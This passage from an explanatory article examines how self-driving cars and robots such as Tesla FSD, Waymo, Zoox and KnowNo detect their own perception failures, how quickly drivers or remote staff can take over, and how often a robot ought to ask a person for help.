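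A blinded camera is hard to detect because an image in which glare or dust hides a car can look like an image of an empty road. If the software mistakes one for the other, it predicts a clear path, with no sign that the driver should take over. A monitor that uses the same images may make the same mistake. Since Tesla moved away from radar in 2021, its software has had no second type of sensor to check the road ahead.

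When the software loses a vehicle it was tracking, the way the track ended is a useful clue. A car 40 m ahead can't vanish, so if its track ends without the car turning off or changing lanes, the cameras most likely can no longer see it. Cruise's software had a similar clue when a pedestrian disappeared a few meters in front of the robotaxi. Checking how a track ended can't help with a vehicle that FSD never detected.

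In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said its "direct photon-counting" technique eliminates the loss of vision from glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released the updated detection system or which cars had it.

### Smoke that the software didn't detect

Zoox's robotaxis have no driver who could notice a hazard the software misses. In July 2026, the company recalled 105 of its driving systems because the software might fail to detect heavy smoke and drive into it, particularly at active emergency scenes. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026) says this could lead to a crash or obstruct firefighters. Zoox has updated the software, but the notice doesn't describe the change.

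Remote staff could easily recognize smoke in a camera image, but if a robotaxi contacts them only when its software detects a problem, they won't see the image when the software misses the smoke. A fire department can also help by sharing the location of a fire, so that the company can keep its cars away whether or not they can detect the smoke. Waymo's cars will now receive news of power cuts in a similar way.

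### How quickly a person can take over

A robot can only rely on a person if it can wait safely for the answer, and the three systems differ greatly in this.

| System | What leads to a request | Who responds | What the robot does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | Several options remain, or none | A person nearby | Stands still at little cost |
| Waymo at a dark signal | The software wants confirmation | Remote staff | Stands in the road |
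| Tesla FSD | The software detects poor camera vision | The driver | Keeps moving |

If a driver takes 3 seconds to respond, the upper end of the typical range at night, and then brakes at 6 m/s², a warning about a stopped vehicle ahead has to come at least this early:

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Latest useful warning before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 44 m | 3.9 seconds |
| 45 mph | 94 m | 4.7 seconds |
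| 65 mph | 158 m | 5.4 seconds |

A warning one second before impact is too late for a driver who takes more than a second to start braking. A distracted driver may take even longer. The inattentive operator in the Tempe crash braked about 1.7 seconds after looking up at the road, and she had no warning to make her look up sooner.

A driver already watching the road can respond before the software warns them, and Tesla's instructions depend on this. But the driver may be looking into the same glare as the cameras. Even a driver who can see the vehicle ahead doesn't know that FSD no longer detects it, and may wait a moment for the car to brake, as it usually does.

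Remote staff are slower still. Cruise's assistants took up to five seconds to connect after the 2023 crash. At 45 mph, a car travels 100 m in five seconds, and the assistant then has to work out what is happening. Remote staff can advise a stopped car but can't be expected to prevent a collision.

A car can give its driver more time by slowing down as it sounds the warning. Suppose fog limits the view to 60 m. A driver who needs 3 seconds to respond can stop within that distance from about 32 mph, while software that reacts in half a second can stop from about 54 mph. Because the safe speed is lower when the car relies on the driver, the car should slow down before it hands over control.

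### How often a robot should ask

A robot can decide whether to ask a person for help the same way it decides whether to brake, by comparing the penalty for asking with the expected penalty for a mistake. Suppose asking has a penalty of 1. Putting a soda in the wrong drawer might have a penalty of 3, so the robot should ask when its chance of being right is below 67%. Putting a metal bowl in the microwave might have a penalty of 300, so it should ask when that chance is below 99.7%. KnowNo applies the same threshold to both, because every wrong plan counts as one failure against its target.

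*Introspective Planning* (2024) measures two kinds of error separately. The "overask rate" is how often the robot is uncertain about a clear instruction, and the "unsafe rate" is how often it is certain about an unsafe action. A robot with a low overall error rate could still have an unacceptable unsafe rate, which only a separate measure would reveal.

Asking for help is also more disruptive at some times than at others. In the power cut example, a question that had taken half a minute of one person's time came to mean an eight-minute wait in a blocked street. A car that takes the length of the queue into account would save its questions for the situations where a mistake would do the most harm.

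People also start to ignore warnings that are frequent. A designer can respond by making the warnings less intrusive, but a driver is then more likely to miss an important one. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, according to Electrek (2026). NHTSA has asked for every study and internal justification behind that decision.

This comparison fails when the robot's confidence is wrong. A robot that is 99.9% confident in a false answer won't ask for help, even about the metal bowl. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch such errors would make the robot ask too many questions. A person can still estimate how common the errors are by checking a random sample of the decisions the robot made alone. In the *DROM* test, 13% of those decisions were wrong, so someone who reviewed 20 of them at random would have had about a 95% chance of finding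 at least one error. The review can happen hours later, so it doesn't delay the robot, but it can't prevent the errors it finds.
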